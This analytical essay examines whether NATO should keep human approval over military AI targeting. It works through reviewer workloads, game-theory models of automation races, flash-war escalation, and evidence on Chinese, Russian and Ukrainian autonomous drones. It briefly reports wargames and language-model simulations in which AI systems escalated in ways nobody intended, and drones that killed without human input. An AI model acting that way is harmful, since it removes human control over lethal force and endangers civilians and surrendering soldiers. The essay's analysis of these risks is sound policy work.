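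The two accounts imply different remedies. If the problem was that reviewers had only 20 seconds per name, a longer check might have caught more mistakes. If the problem was that commanders accepted a low level of confidence, they had already decided to tolerate more wrong names, and reviewers who applied their rule correctly would have passed many of them even with more time. Both accounts may be partly right, because a lower threshold puts more names on the list and leaves less time to check each one.

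### Ten reviewers and 7,200 minutes

The figures here are hypothetical. Ten reviewers each working one 12-hour shift have 7,200 minutes in total, if they take no breaks and attend no briefings. They can spend 7.2 minutes on each of 1,000 target nominations, or about 86 seconds on each of 5,000. At 20 seconds each, they could get through 21,600.

Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes. The reviewer opens the newest image, looks up the location in a source other than the targeting database, and considers who may be nearby. Ten reviewers could then complete 60 checks an hour, or 720 in a 12-hour shift.

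| | 1,000 nominations | 5,000 nominations |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchecked at the end of the shift | 280 | 4,280 |
| Reviewers needed to check them all properly | 14 | 70 |
| Time for each if the same ten check them all | 7.2 minutes | 1.44 minutes |

A queue forms when nominations arrive faster than reviewers can check them. If the 1,000 arrive evenly over the shift, about 83 come in each hour and the queue grows by 23. A target nominated at the end of the shift would wait nearly five hours. A mobile missile launcher may have moved by then, though a bridge will still be there. Leaving the surplus for the next day does not help if another 1,000 nominations arrive then.

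The force must then add people, drop targets or shorten the check. New reviewers need training and access to secret intelligence, and a dropped target may be a launcher that fires the next morning. Shortening the check is the easiest choice because nobody has to order it. If a commander wants all 5,000 nominations processed by evening and adds no reviewers, the existing ones must spend less time on each.

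The Cipher Brief article expresses doubt that review can be worth the time, because repeating the software's work loses the speed and anything less adds little safety. This overlooks that checking a proposed target can be much easier than finding it. An analyst might need days to find a launcher in 10,000 images but only minutes to confirm that one image shows a launcher. Such a check can catch false proposals but not launchers that the software missed.

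Reviewers can also divide their time unequally. With 1,000 nominations, they could spend four minutes on each of 800 targets in empty desert or at sea, and 20 minutes on each of 200 near homes, for the same total of 7,200 minutes. But somebody has to sort the targets first, and if staff rely on the targeting database to do it, a school recorded as part of an isolated military base could get only four minutes of review.

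## Why would a rival's automation push NATO to automate?

Advocates of faster automation argue that if a rival lets machines decide, NATO must do the same or lose. A headquarters can make more time for each target by adding reviewers or shortening the target list, but these advocates say the time available also depends on the enemy.

In March 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would delegate authority to machines only where events outpace human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he added that a competitor might be "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and that Washington would then have to decide how to compete. Altmann and Sauer quote him in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) as evidence that a race for speed leads towards autonomous weapons, which they oppose. The British minister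 Al Carns used similar reasoning ten years after Work.

The argument has four steps:

1. Speed decides who wins an engagement.
2. Human approval takes time that matters.
3. Rivals will stop requiring approval.
4. A side that keeps requiring it will therefore lose.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief explains why human approval might matter. AI can cut the time needed to observe and orient to almost nothing, but the decision cycle can't run faster than the person who decides. A rival that removes that person no longer has this limit. The article applies this argument only to situations in which attacks move much faster than defences, and accepts that people should make most military decisions. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many decisions involve such situations.

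### Where seconds count

Waiting for human approval does no harm if the force has time to spare. Suppose a mobile missile launcher will drive off in 20 minutes. Finding it and choosing a weapon takes five minutes, and the force's own missile takes eight minutes to reach it, which leaves seven minutes for approval. The missile will still arrive in time after a five-minute check, but if the check takes ten minutes, the launcher will be gone.

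| Decision | What sets the deadline | Does approval cost the engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting rockets, missiles or drones | Their arrival | Often, because the crew has seconds |
| Closing a gap in a computer network | The first attack through it | Sometimes, and more often as attackers speed up |
| Striking a mobile launcher | Its departure | Only if the check takes longer than the minutes to spare |
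| Striking a bridge | The operation's timetable | Rarely |
| Planning a campaign | The movement of troops and supplies | Hardly ever |

Armed forces have already automated much of the defence in the first row. Altmann and Sauer describe those defences as fixed in place or mounted on ships and trailers, firing at objects and repeating programmed actions within tight limits. The weapons they worry about would operate for long periods in open surroundings and attack vehicles with people inside. The need for speed is clearest for the defences, where NATO members have already accepted automatic fire, but this is weak evidence that a drone hunting for lorries needs to fire automatically too.

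Air combat is a better example for the advocates. In 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recounts. Altmann and Sauer write that an autonomous drone avoids the delay of sending data to a remote operator and waiting for a command. But neither side in the simulation had to work out whether the other aircraft was hostile, which may be the hardest part of the decision over a crowded border.

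In cyber defence, The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker maintained by a coalition of security researchers. It measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that exploits it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and the tracker projects one minute by 2028. AI tools can now both find flaws and write fixes, but a person usually reviews a fix before it is applied. If the review takes an hour, it can be finished before an attack that comes a day after disclosure, but not before one that comes a minute after. The projection may be wrong, but some attackers are already much faster than the average.

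The article treats cyber defence as the easier case for automation because a mistake is less likely to kill anyone. Unlike a missile strike, a bad patch to an isolated system can often be undone.

Some of the delay in human approval comes from seeking authorization rather than from thinking about the decision. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) recommends that allies agree in advance on what would trigger a response and delegate authority to commanders when time is short. A duty officer already authorized to fire could need ten seconds, while a request to a national capital could take hours. Delegation can remove most of that delay and still leave the decision to a person. But the officer may know less than the capital about the political consequences, so delegation works best for decisions where those consequences are limited.

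Militaries also have reasons to automate besides speed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that remote-controlled weapons need operators and are vulnerable to jamming. Jamming can block human approval even when there is plenty of time to decide. Kunertova adds that armies with too few recruits will want machines that need fewer people. These pressures are not part of the four-step argument, and they would remain even if every rival agreed to slow down.

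### What Boyd meant by getting ahead

People who describe war as a race between decision cycles usually cite Boyd's OODA loop, but Boyd did not think speed alone was enough. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, traces how the idea changed. As a fighter pilot in Korea, Boyd saw that pilots who went through the cycle faster gained a decisive edge. In his later lectures, he gave most weight to orientation, the step in which people use experience, culture and new information to make sense of events. He came to argue that the real advantage lay in disrupting the enemy's orientation until confusion spread.

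American pilots over Vietnam had radar and guided missiles, but one of their main missiles, the Sparrow, succeeded less than 12 per cent of the time. In 1969 the US Navy started its Top Gun programme, which gave crews realistic practice in air combat, and Raska reports that their performance improved dramatically. The training probably improved both their speed and their judgment, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Still, the episode shows that a force can gain an advantage by training the people who make its decisions.

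Daniels (2021) also objects, in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, that an enemy may not think in the same way or have the same information, so "outpacing" its decisions may mean little. Daniels adds that the best moment to act may come later than the earliest possible one. For example, a brigade that reacts to a feint within seconds sends its reserves to the wrong place sooner. Daniels also doubts that the loop, which began as a model of a duel between two pilots, fits a headquarters where hundreds of people decide at different speeds.

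An enemy can also exploit a defense's speed. Suppose an attacker sends 40 cheap decoys ahead of ten missiles, and the base has 30 interceptors. A system that fires at each target as soon as it appears will have no interceptors left when the missiles arrive. A crew that takes 20 seconds to notice that the decoys fly strangely may save its interceptors for the missiles. The defense in this example depends on telling missiles from decoys, and better software might do that sooner than the crew, in which case automatic fire would again be the better choice.

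The experts Kunertova consulted expected enemies to blind sensors and feed software data that fits no pattern. They also judged people to be the most vulnerable part of a military AI system, more so than its data, algorithms or computers, because people fall for phishing, have biases and lose skills they no longer practise. Keeping a person in the loop therefore doesn't protect a system from deception unless that person has training and independent information.

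The criticism of the OODA race is weakest for rocket defence, because engineers and commanders have done most of the orienting before the attack by deciding what counts as a threat. It is much stronger for deliberate strikes. American staff had the coordinates of the school at Minab in good time but misunderstood what was there, and if they had decided faster, they would have made the same mistake earlier.

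### Would rivals really give up approval?

Chinese and Russian commanders, like NATO's, have reasons to keep people involved, whatever their countries have fielded so far. Altmann and Sauer note that autonomous weapons could fire on their own side faster than anyone could intervene, which encourages armed forces to keep people as a fail-safe.

The Soviet Union's Cold War Perimeter system is a reason to doubt that an authoritarian rival will automate everything it can. According to most accounts, as described in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), if the system detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff didn't respond, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to launch. Experts disagree about how it functioned and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it. If these accounts are right, the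 Soviet Union automated the launch order in case its leaders were killed, but still relied on officers to carry it out. However, one old nuclear system can't show what a drone commander would do today.

NATO may not be able to tell whether a rival has automated its weapons. Altmann and Sauer argue that making a remote-controlled drone autonomous is largely a matter of software, so the two kinds can look identical in a photograph. Allied planners would then have to guess at the rival's policy when choosing their own.

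### A game with two players

In a simple game theory model of that choice, NATO and a rival each decide whether to keep human approval or automate, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that side.

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| NATO keeps approval | NATO 3, rival 3 | NATO 1, rival 4 |
| NATO automates | NATO 4, rival 1 | NATO 2, rival 2 |

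If the rival keeps human approval, NATO gets 4 by automating and 3 by keeping human approval too. If the rival automates, NATO gets 2 by automating and 1 by keeping human approval. NATO therefore does better by automating whatever the rival does, and the rival faces the same choice. So both automate and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept human approval.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory tests for AI models, uses the same structure in a scenario where a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment. With this structure, NATO would automate even if it were certain that the rival would not, so the competitive argument no longer depends on its claim about what rivals will do.

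The result can change if automation causes accidents. Let *c* be the average harm from accidents to a side that automates, including lost aircraft, dead civilians and unintended fighting. If the rival keeps approval, NATO now gets 4 − *c* from automating and 3 from keeping approval. If the rival automates, NATO gets 2 − *c* from automating and 1 from keeping approval. In both cases, keeping approval is better if *c* is greater than 1.

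Even rare accidents can change whether automating is worthwhile. If one accident would mean a loss of 40 points on this scale, a 2 per cent chance of it gives a *c* of 0.8 and automating is still worthwhile, but a 3 per cent chance gives 1.2 and it no longer is. To choose correctly, a government would need to know the risk of a rare disaster to within a percentage point, and it can't learn that from a few successful exercises.

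The two sides may also have different accident costs. Suppose *c* is 1.5 for NATO but only 0.5 for a rival that cares less about civilian deaths. If the rival automates and NATO keeps approval, the rival gets 3.5 and NATO gets 1. NATO would get only 0.5 if it automated too, so a rival's automation can put NATO at a disadvantage without making automation its best reply. The last step of the competitive argument leaves out this possibility.

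### When beliefs decide the outcome

In another version of the game, accidents don't reduce the payoffs (*c* = 0), but a side that automates alone gets 2.5 instead of 4. The payoff might be lower because the technology works less well than expected, or because other governments turn against whoever automates first. If the rival keeps approval, NATO now does better by keeping it too (3 rather than 2.5). If the rival automates, NATO still does better by automating (2 rather than 1).

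Each side then automates only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do so. Let *p* be the probability NATO assigns to the rival automating. Keeping human approval is worth 3 − 2*p* on average and automating is worth 2.5 − 0.5*p*, so automating is better once *p* exceeds one third. At 40 per cent, for example, the two values are 2.2 and 2.3, so NATO would give up human approval even though it believed the rival would probably keep it.

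Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. GT-HarmBench uses it to represent the adoption of safe practices. Each side's choice in a stag hunt depends on what it believes the other will do. If intelligence reports or sales brochures exaggerate a rival's progress, NATO may automate in response. The rival will see this and automate too, which will make the reports look accurate.

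One of Kunertova's scenarios for the future, "minority report", describes a similar process. AI brings no decisive military advantage, but exaggerated claims make governments afraid of falling behind, so they rush fully autonomous prototypes forward before they finish evaluating their safety. Horowitz argues that people tend to overestimate how well a technology works early in its life, though they may later trust it too little. In the early period, a government would therefore overestimate the gain from automating and underestimate *c*, and both errors favour automation.

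### What the game leaves out

In the game, automation is a single choice for the whole force. In practice, NATO can let machines intercept rockets and still require human approval for strikes on buildings. If a rival automates its air defences, that creates little need for NATO to automate its target lists.

It also treats NATO as one player, though it has 32 governments with their own forces. Suppose one member automates, and the resulting accidents do 0.5 units of harm to that member and 2.5 in total to allies drawn into the fighting. The member goes ahead because it weighs its gain against 0.5, while the alliance as a whole would have to count 3. Civilians in the war zone are not players, so harm to them affects the result only to the extent that a government cares about it or suffers consequences from it.

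Real rivals also choose repeatedly. They watch each other for years, can reverse some decisions and may negotiate limits. Repetition makes restraint easier if each side can see what the other does and respond, but this is harder when software settings are hidden. NATO also has more than one rival, and a setting it chooses with Russia in mind may alarm China.

The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody has measured the payoffs. People who disagree about automation often disagree, without saying so, about how much a side gains by automating alone and how much it loses from accidents. NATO would learn more about both from testing automated systems against realistic decoys, jamming and civilian traffic than from another claim that rivals are racing ahead.

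### When automated forces meet

Accidents may become more likely or more serious when both sides automate. In Foreign Policy (2018), Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, compared the danger to flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. He warned that a "flash war" would be far worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws the same comparison and notes that a market crash costs only money.

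A flash war could start even if every machine followed its orders. For example, NATO and Russian drones might patrol opposite sides of a border with orders to return fire automatically. Jamming could make one drone's software register an attack that never happened, and the drone would shoot. If each side answered every shot with two, and each reply took five seconds, the sixth reply would consist of 64 shots and come half a minute after the original error. The duty officers may not have had time to call anyone by then.

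Real fighting would probably develop more slowly. Missiles take time to reach their targets, launchers run out of ammunition, and sensible engineers would limit how many shots a system may fire without a new order. But a limit on each system does not ensure that hundreds of them will stop together. And nobody can rehearse the exchange with the enemy's actual software, because the enemy keeps it secret.

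To include this danger in the game, we can subtract 0.5 from the original payoff of any side that automates, and another 0.8 from each side if both do. A side that automates alone then gets 3.5, but if both automate, each gets only 0.7. If the rival has already automated, NATO now does better by keeping approval, which gives it 1. This is the game of chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve. Each side would like to automate first and make the other hold back, but if both automate at once, they get the worst result.

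*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes a similar result in a wargame. Players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals involved in deterrence, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. For example, when an aircraft turns away, software may register only a better angle for a shot and miss a sign of retreat that a pilot may recognise.

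This was one exploratory game, so it shows how unintended escalation could happen but not how likely it is. Simulations with language models have a similar limit. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which AI agents ran eight imaginary states. All five models tested escalated in some form, even from neutral starting conditions. Those models are several generations old, and running a state in a game is a different task from controlling an interceptor.

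Kunertova's study offers more recent evidence, some of it reassuring. The Atlantic Council produced it with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, which also funded it. The researchers reviewed published work, interviewed experts and held a closed workshop in Washington. Participants considered a fast and lethal attack on the Baltic region by masses of AI-enabled drones, then ranked seven possible responses by how escalatory each seemed.

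Diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, tended to come first, often together. Conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers followed. Participants saw economic sanctions as a slower tool. They thought a nuclear weapon designed to destroy electronics was the least likely and most escalatory response, and agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

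The workshop concluded that escalation depends on what an attack hits, how much damage it does and whether people die, rather than on the use of military AI in itself. Participants considered nearby enemy troops more escalatory than an attack by an AI-powered swarm. But the study also found that AI's speed, autonomy and opacity can raise the risk of inadvertent escalation, because officials under pressure may rely on compromised outputs or be unable to tell enemy interference from a malfunction.

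These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of escalation. The ranking shows which responses experts would choose after deliberation. In a flash war, nobody has time to choose, so the participants' restraint would help only if some decisions were still left to humans. The study's main forecast is that AI will speed up operations while existing rules keep escalation under control. Flash wars are part of a scenario it describes as less likely but more dangerous.

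Where nuclear weapons are involved, NATO and Russia can each push the other to automate. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to automate its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. If NATO's faster surveillance and targeting made Russia fear for its missiles, Russia would have more reason to automate its response. NATO could then cite Russia's automation as proof that it had been right to speed up. Horowitz also warns that evidence on AI and nuclear stability is too limited for a firm conclusion, and that AI's risks might instead make leaders more cautious.

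His example of what a person can contribute is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack in 1983. Petrov correctly reported a malfunction instead. The system did not use AI, but a modern AI replacement would share one of its difficulties, because there are almost no real attacks to train it on and its developers would have to use simulated ones.

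### The case for moving faster

The best argument for faster automation is the need to defend against mass attacks. At five seconds per drone, as in the earlier example, a base with one minute to judge 300 drones would need 25 operators on duty day and night, or an automatic defence. An automatic defence might also deter an attack, because a rival has less reason to send drones if it doesn't expect them to get through. Scale AI (2026) similarly argues that deterrence grows when an adversary knows that NATO can see the battlefield more clearly. The company sells AI to armed forces and so has a commercial interest in this claim, but the argument about base defence doesn't depend on it.

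Advocates can also point out that waiting is risky. Engineers need years to test an automatic mode, and crews need years to learn when to trust it. A government that begins only after its rival has automated may have to switch on an unfamiliar system in the middle of a crisis, when accidents would do the most harm. The Cipher Brief argues that armed forces must gather evidence of when to trust these systems through hostile testing and realistic trials, and that competition is no excuse for skipping this work. On the advocates' view, NATO should develop automatic modes now, even if it hopes to leave them off.

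Where an officer can't really check the software's work, The Cipher Brief recommends either giving the officer a real task, by slowing the system or narrowing its scope, or admitting that the machine is deciding and designing the safeguards accordingly. Someone who cares mainly about civilian safety could accept that advice too.

Critics reply that winning wars takes more than speed. An essay in War on the Rocks calls the argument from competition "not necessarily wrong" but "incomplete". It argues that restraint keeps alliances together, maintains public consent for operations and gives democracies influence over international rules. Even a lawful strike may lead local people to stop giving an army intelligence. The essay supports this with reasoning rather than measurements, and legitimacy can't stop an incoming missile. But legitimacy matters more to NATO than to a single state, because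 each member can withhold its forces.

Fewer errors are also a military advantage. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI-powered weapons may be unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings and that this threatens military effectiveness. Suppose a brigade has 100 missiles. If it fires automatically, it uses them all in an hour, and 70 hit real targets. If people check each target, it fires 30 an hour, and 27 of those hit real targets. Automatic firing leads by 70 hits to 27 after one hour, but with human checks the brigade reaches 90 hits by the time it has fired all its missiles, after three hours and 20 minutes.

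The brigade that checks its targets does better if they are bridges and depots, but worse if they are launchers that leave within the hour. It also has to survive long enough to fire its last missile, which may depend on an automatic defence against the enemy's drones. The brigade that skips the check has fired 30 missiles at things that were not targets. If one of those was a school, an ally may close its airspace to the next mission, and the detour would then take more time than the brigade saved by skipping the check.

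## How far have China, Russia and Ukraine handed decisions to machines?

A British defence official told the Financial Times in 2026 that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor. Testing that claim requires separating what a rival says from what it is building and what its forces have done in combat. Russia and Ukraine both use software that can steer a drone into its target after jamming has cut off the pilot. There is much less evidence that software has also chosen the target. There is no combat evidence either way for China, whose army has not fought a major war since 1979.

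### What Chinese officers write and what the army tries to buy

China's leader, Xi Jinping, wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to become a world-class force by mid-century. The last stage of his plan is "intelligentization", which means using AI to manage the data from modern weapons, speed up decisions and automate some of those weapons. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, reviews more than 100 journal articles from January 2024 to July 2025, along with officers' statements and press reports.

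Some of these authors sound like the rival that advocates of automation fear. Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote that intelligent systems could shorten the OODA loop and make "instant kills" possible. Gao and Chen, from an air defence brigade, described targeting as a kind of order dispatch. Software would receive a live list of targets, compare the available weapons, estimate the damage each would do, assign the strikes and close the kill chain "autonomously". The passage that Wang and colleagues translated includes no step where an officer approves a strike, though one might still approve the list.

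But these are proposals, and Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up the OODA loop or to make machines fight together, with no evidence of concrete use. They relied on open sources, so they could have missed a secret programme. The most tangible example they cite is a state television report from January 2026, in which researchers at a military university said one operator could control more than 200 drones. One person cannot steer 200 drones by hand, so software must do most of the flying. But the example given was reconnaissance, and it does not show who would approve an attack.

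The PLA's purchasing notices are more concrete. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to track ships, detect submarines and combine data from different sensors. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, fixing and tracking targets, which come before anyone approves a strike. One notice asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

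A request shows what an army wants, but not whether a supplier delivered it. Most of these requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The collection also leaves out classified documents and contains no requests for major weapons. It is good evidence that China is pursuing decision-support systems like Maven, but weak evidence of how much China allows its autonomous weapons to do.

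### Chinese reasons for caution

The PLA's own newspaper, the PLA Daily, still says that commanders decide. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles. The number that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision over AI-supported operations, or responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of this increase came from the newspaper writing more about AI. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share carrying this message grew only from about 5 to 6 per cent.

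Lim counted keywords in the PLA Daily, which prints only what the military leadership authorizes. His figures therefore show the army's official position, which may differ from what its officers believe or would do in a war. A typical article, from 31 December 2024, states that AI "must remain a tool guided by human judgment" (quoted in The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, 2025). The PLA Daily also accepts that commanders may delegate limited autonomy if they can still intervene. That would allow a human on the loop, so the Chinese principle is about as flexible as NATO's.

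Chinese officers and researchers also have practical worries. Wang and colleagues found articles about the shortage of realistic combat data, hidden backdoors, and fake signals that an enemy might use to deceive the software. Other authors warned of "information cocoons", in which a commander overlooks any explanation the system has not offered. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argued that AI cannot take responsibility for actions, so its users must understand its limits and establish who is accountable. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 earlier Chinese articles, published from 2020 to 2022, about obstacles to military AI.

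The caution in published Chinese writing is mostly about whether military AI will work and who will be accountable for it. NATO officers share many of these concerns. Wang and colleagues found little Chinese discussion of escalation or of AI acting beyond human control, so the published caution is less reassuring about the risk of a flash war than about the risk of a badly tested weapon.

The Communist Party's wish to control the army may also slow China's move to automation. *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports that some PLA researchers want to give junior commanders more freedom because future wars will demand faster decisions. It concludes that the change is likely to be uneven and incomplete because Beijing strongly prefers centralized command. Leaders who will not let junior commanders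 act on their own judgment may be just as reluctant to delegate decisions to drones.

The same distrust could also encourage automation, since software has no political ambitions. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, raises the possibility of using AI in command to overcome disloyalty. By 2026, purges had left only two of the seven seats on China's top military body filled, and Lim argues that Xi may be hoping AI can make up for commanders he does not trust. But Lim also points out that officers who have watched their superiors disappear may exaggerate how ready their units are, and decision-support software that uses their reports will repeat the exaggeration. Software that recognises ships in satellite images would be much less affected.

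China's declared rule for decision support is therefore to keep a human in the loop, and its public writing and purchases are broadly consistent with that. Its policy on autonomous weapons may be better described as allowing a human on the loop. Outsiders cannot be confident in either case about what Chinese forces would do in a war.

### A very narrow ban

China says that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable, but it defines them so narrowly that few weapons would qualify. In a working paper that the United Nations (2022) published, China listed five basic characteristics of such a weapon: it is lethal, acts without human intervention or control during the entire task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and evolves in ways people do not control. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, a weapon must have all five before the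 ban applies. China had already used a similarly narrow definition in 2018, as Lawfare reported.

China's proposed ban would not cover a drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself if its operator had an abort button. It would also not cover a drone that had no abort button and was ordered to attack everyone in an area, as long as its software could not change itself. China says weapons outside the ban need "appropriate" human involvement, a term as vague in its policy as in NATO's.

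The definition shows that China wants to keep its options open, but so do some NATO members. France's ban is also narrow, and the American directive bans no class of autonomous weapon. China's narrow ban is therefore poor evidence that it is less cautious than the allies.

### What captured Russian drones show

Russia has disclosed less about its policy. UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) includes a working paper on international law and autonomous weapons that Russia submitted to the UN talks in 2022. Russian diplomats have accepted human control in principle but argued that each state should choose what form that control takes. Almost any weapon could satisfy that position, so outsiders have learned more from drones that Ukraine has captured.

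Russia's Lancet-3 is a loitering munition with a Jetson module, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia that can analyse images during flight. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* concluded that this allows the drone to "autonomously seek and track specific objects". The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, says Russia first used drones with machine vision in the second half of 2023, with the Lancet-3. It adds that such drones could not yet distinguish targets independently and still relied on people.

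Both institutes may be right, because "seeking" an object can mean finding a vehicle again after a pilot has marked it. That is a much easier task for software than deciding which of five vehicles is military. On this evidence, a human was probably in the loop when a Lancet's target was chosen, even if nobody could intervene at the end of the flight.

Ukraine has made a stronger claim about the V2U, a strike drone that Russian forces have used near Sumy. Ukrainian military intelligence says its key feature is the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", as quoted in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025). The captured drones contained a Chinese minicomputer with a newer Jetson module. They also carried a downward-facing laser sensor, which might help them navigate by the shape of the ground,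 according to *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (Long War Journal, 2025). Russia has reportedly flown V2Us in groups of two to about six.

The V2U also has a communications link, which a fully autonomous drone would not need. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes a two-way connection over the mobile phone network. Operators can take manual control through a Ukrainian SIM card, according to United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. While the link worked, an operator could approve each target or watch the drone choose its own. If the link failed and the drone kept choosing targets, the human would be out of the loop.

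The V2U's parts are not enough to establish whether it selects targets. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* explains that the drone can use its camera and computer to navigate by comparing the ground with images loaded before the flight. With well-trained software, it could also detect and attack Ukrainian forces, and should be able to recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers. Ukrainian intelligence may have examined the software too, but outsiders cannot check its conclusion, and it has reasons to draw attention to Western parts in Russian weapons. The V2U plausibly selects targets, but public evidence does not confirm it.

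Russia's upgraded Shahed attack drones raise the same problem. They carry a Jetson computer that United24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones with Nvidia AI and Western Tech* describes as "believed to enable" target recognition and autonomous guidance.

### Ukraine's drones under jamming

Ukraine, a NATO partner but not a member, has stronger reasons to automate than any ally. One is jamming. The pilot of a first-person-view drone steers by the picture from its camera, but a jammer near the target may cut the link before the drone arrives. Terminal guidance is meant to solve this. The pilot marks the target, such as an armoured vehicle, while the picture is still clear, and software on the drone tracks it from frame to frame and steers the drone into it after the link is lost.

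A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour takes 30 seconds to cover the last 500 metres to its target. The pilot chooses the vehicle to attack, but nobody can call off the attack during those 30 seconds. Ukrainian companies sell the software for this final approach separately, and it can be installed on many kinds of drones, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

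Some Ukrainian drones also coordinate with one another. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes software from the company Swarmer that lets a small group of drones decide which attacks first and when, after a person has set the target. "You set the target and they do the rest," said an officer whose unit had used the software more than 100 times.

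The danger to drone operators and a shortage of soldiers add to the pressure to automate. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, and that frontline units have only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorized strength. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield".

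His near-term goal is to let operators fly drones from anywhere in Ukraine. A pilot in Lviv who watches the video and picks the target is as much in the loop as one in a trench. His ultimate goal, full drone autonomy, would also take the choice of target away from the pilot. Neither goal depends much on the race for faster decisions, because a drone that flies itself would save operators' lives even if it took longer to choose a target.

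For now, Ukrainian officers and manufacturers insist that people choose the targets. A spokesperson for Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting interceptor drone, expects AI to enter almost every stage of a flight but says people will still make the final decision about the target, according to a Politico report relayed by the Romanian outlet Știrile ProTV. In the same report, Major Ben Schiff, a US Army software specialist, says both Ukraine and Russia still rely on people to control their drones, apart from short periods of autonomy.

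Companies that want Western customers have a motive to say this, and interceptors such as Octopus, which need no approval for each shot, are already an exception. Semafor also reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming blocks human control. But The Cipher Brief, which argues for more autonomy, concludes that full autonomy "remains rare" and that most systems use autonomy for navigation or the final approach. The evidence best supports the view that Ukraine keeps a human in the loop for choosing most targets and on the loop for some air defence.

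### Saker Scout and "Terminator mode"

Two reports say that Ukrainian drones have gone further. In September 2023 Ukraine's defence ministry approved the Saker Scout for combat. Shephard Media's *Ukraine approves artificial intelligence-enabled Saker drone for use in combat* reported that the ministry described a reconnaissance drone that detects targets with AI and passes on their coordinates so that other drones can attack. That arrangement could easily keep a human in the loop.

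A company spokesperson told New Scientist that the Scout had also attacked targets by itself. It did so only against objects such as tanks, with no confirmed casualties, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered autonomous attack drone*. The spokesperson admitted that the drone was less reliable without an operator, according to DailyAI's *Drones are killing Russian soldiers autonomously in Ukraine*. If the account is accurate, the human was out of the loop in these attacks, but the evidence comes from the manufacturer.

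The second report appeared in New Scientist on 10 June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, said ten of its drones had killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in 2024 after his side switched them to "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and struck without human input. "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video," Kokhanovskyy said, quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. He added that his company had not repeated the trial.

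This is the clearest claim of a human out of the loop in any of the three countries. Somebody still chose the area, and a commander can keep some control by choosing it carefully. But Kokhanovskyy said the drones would kill everything they saw there. That would include wounded soldiers and soldiers trying to surrender, whom the law protects.

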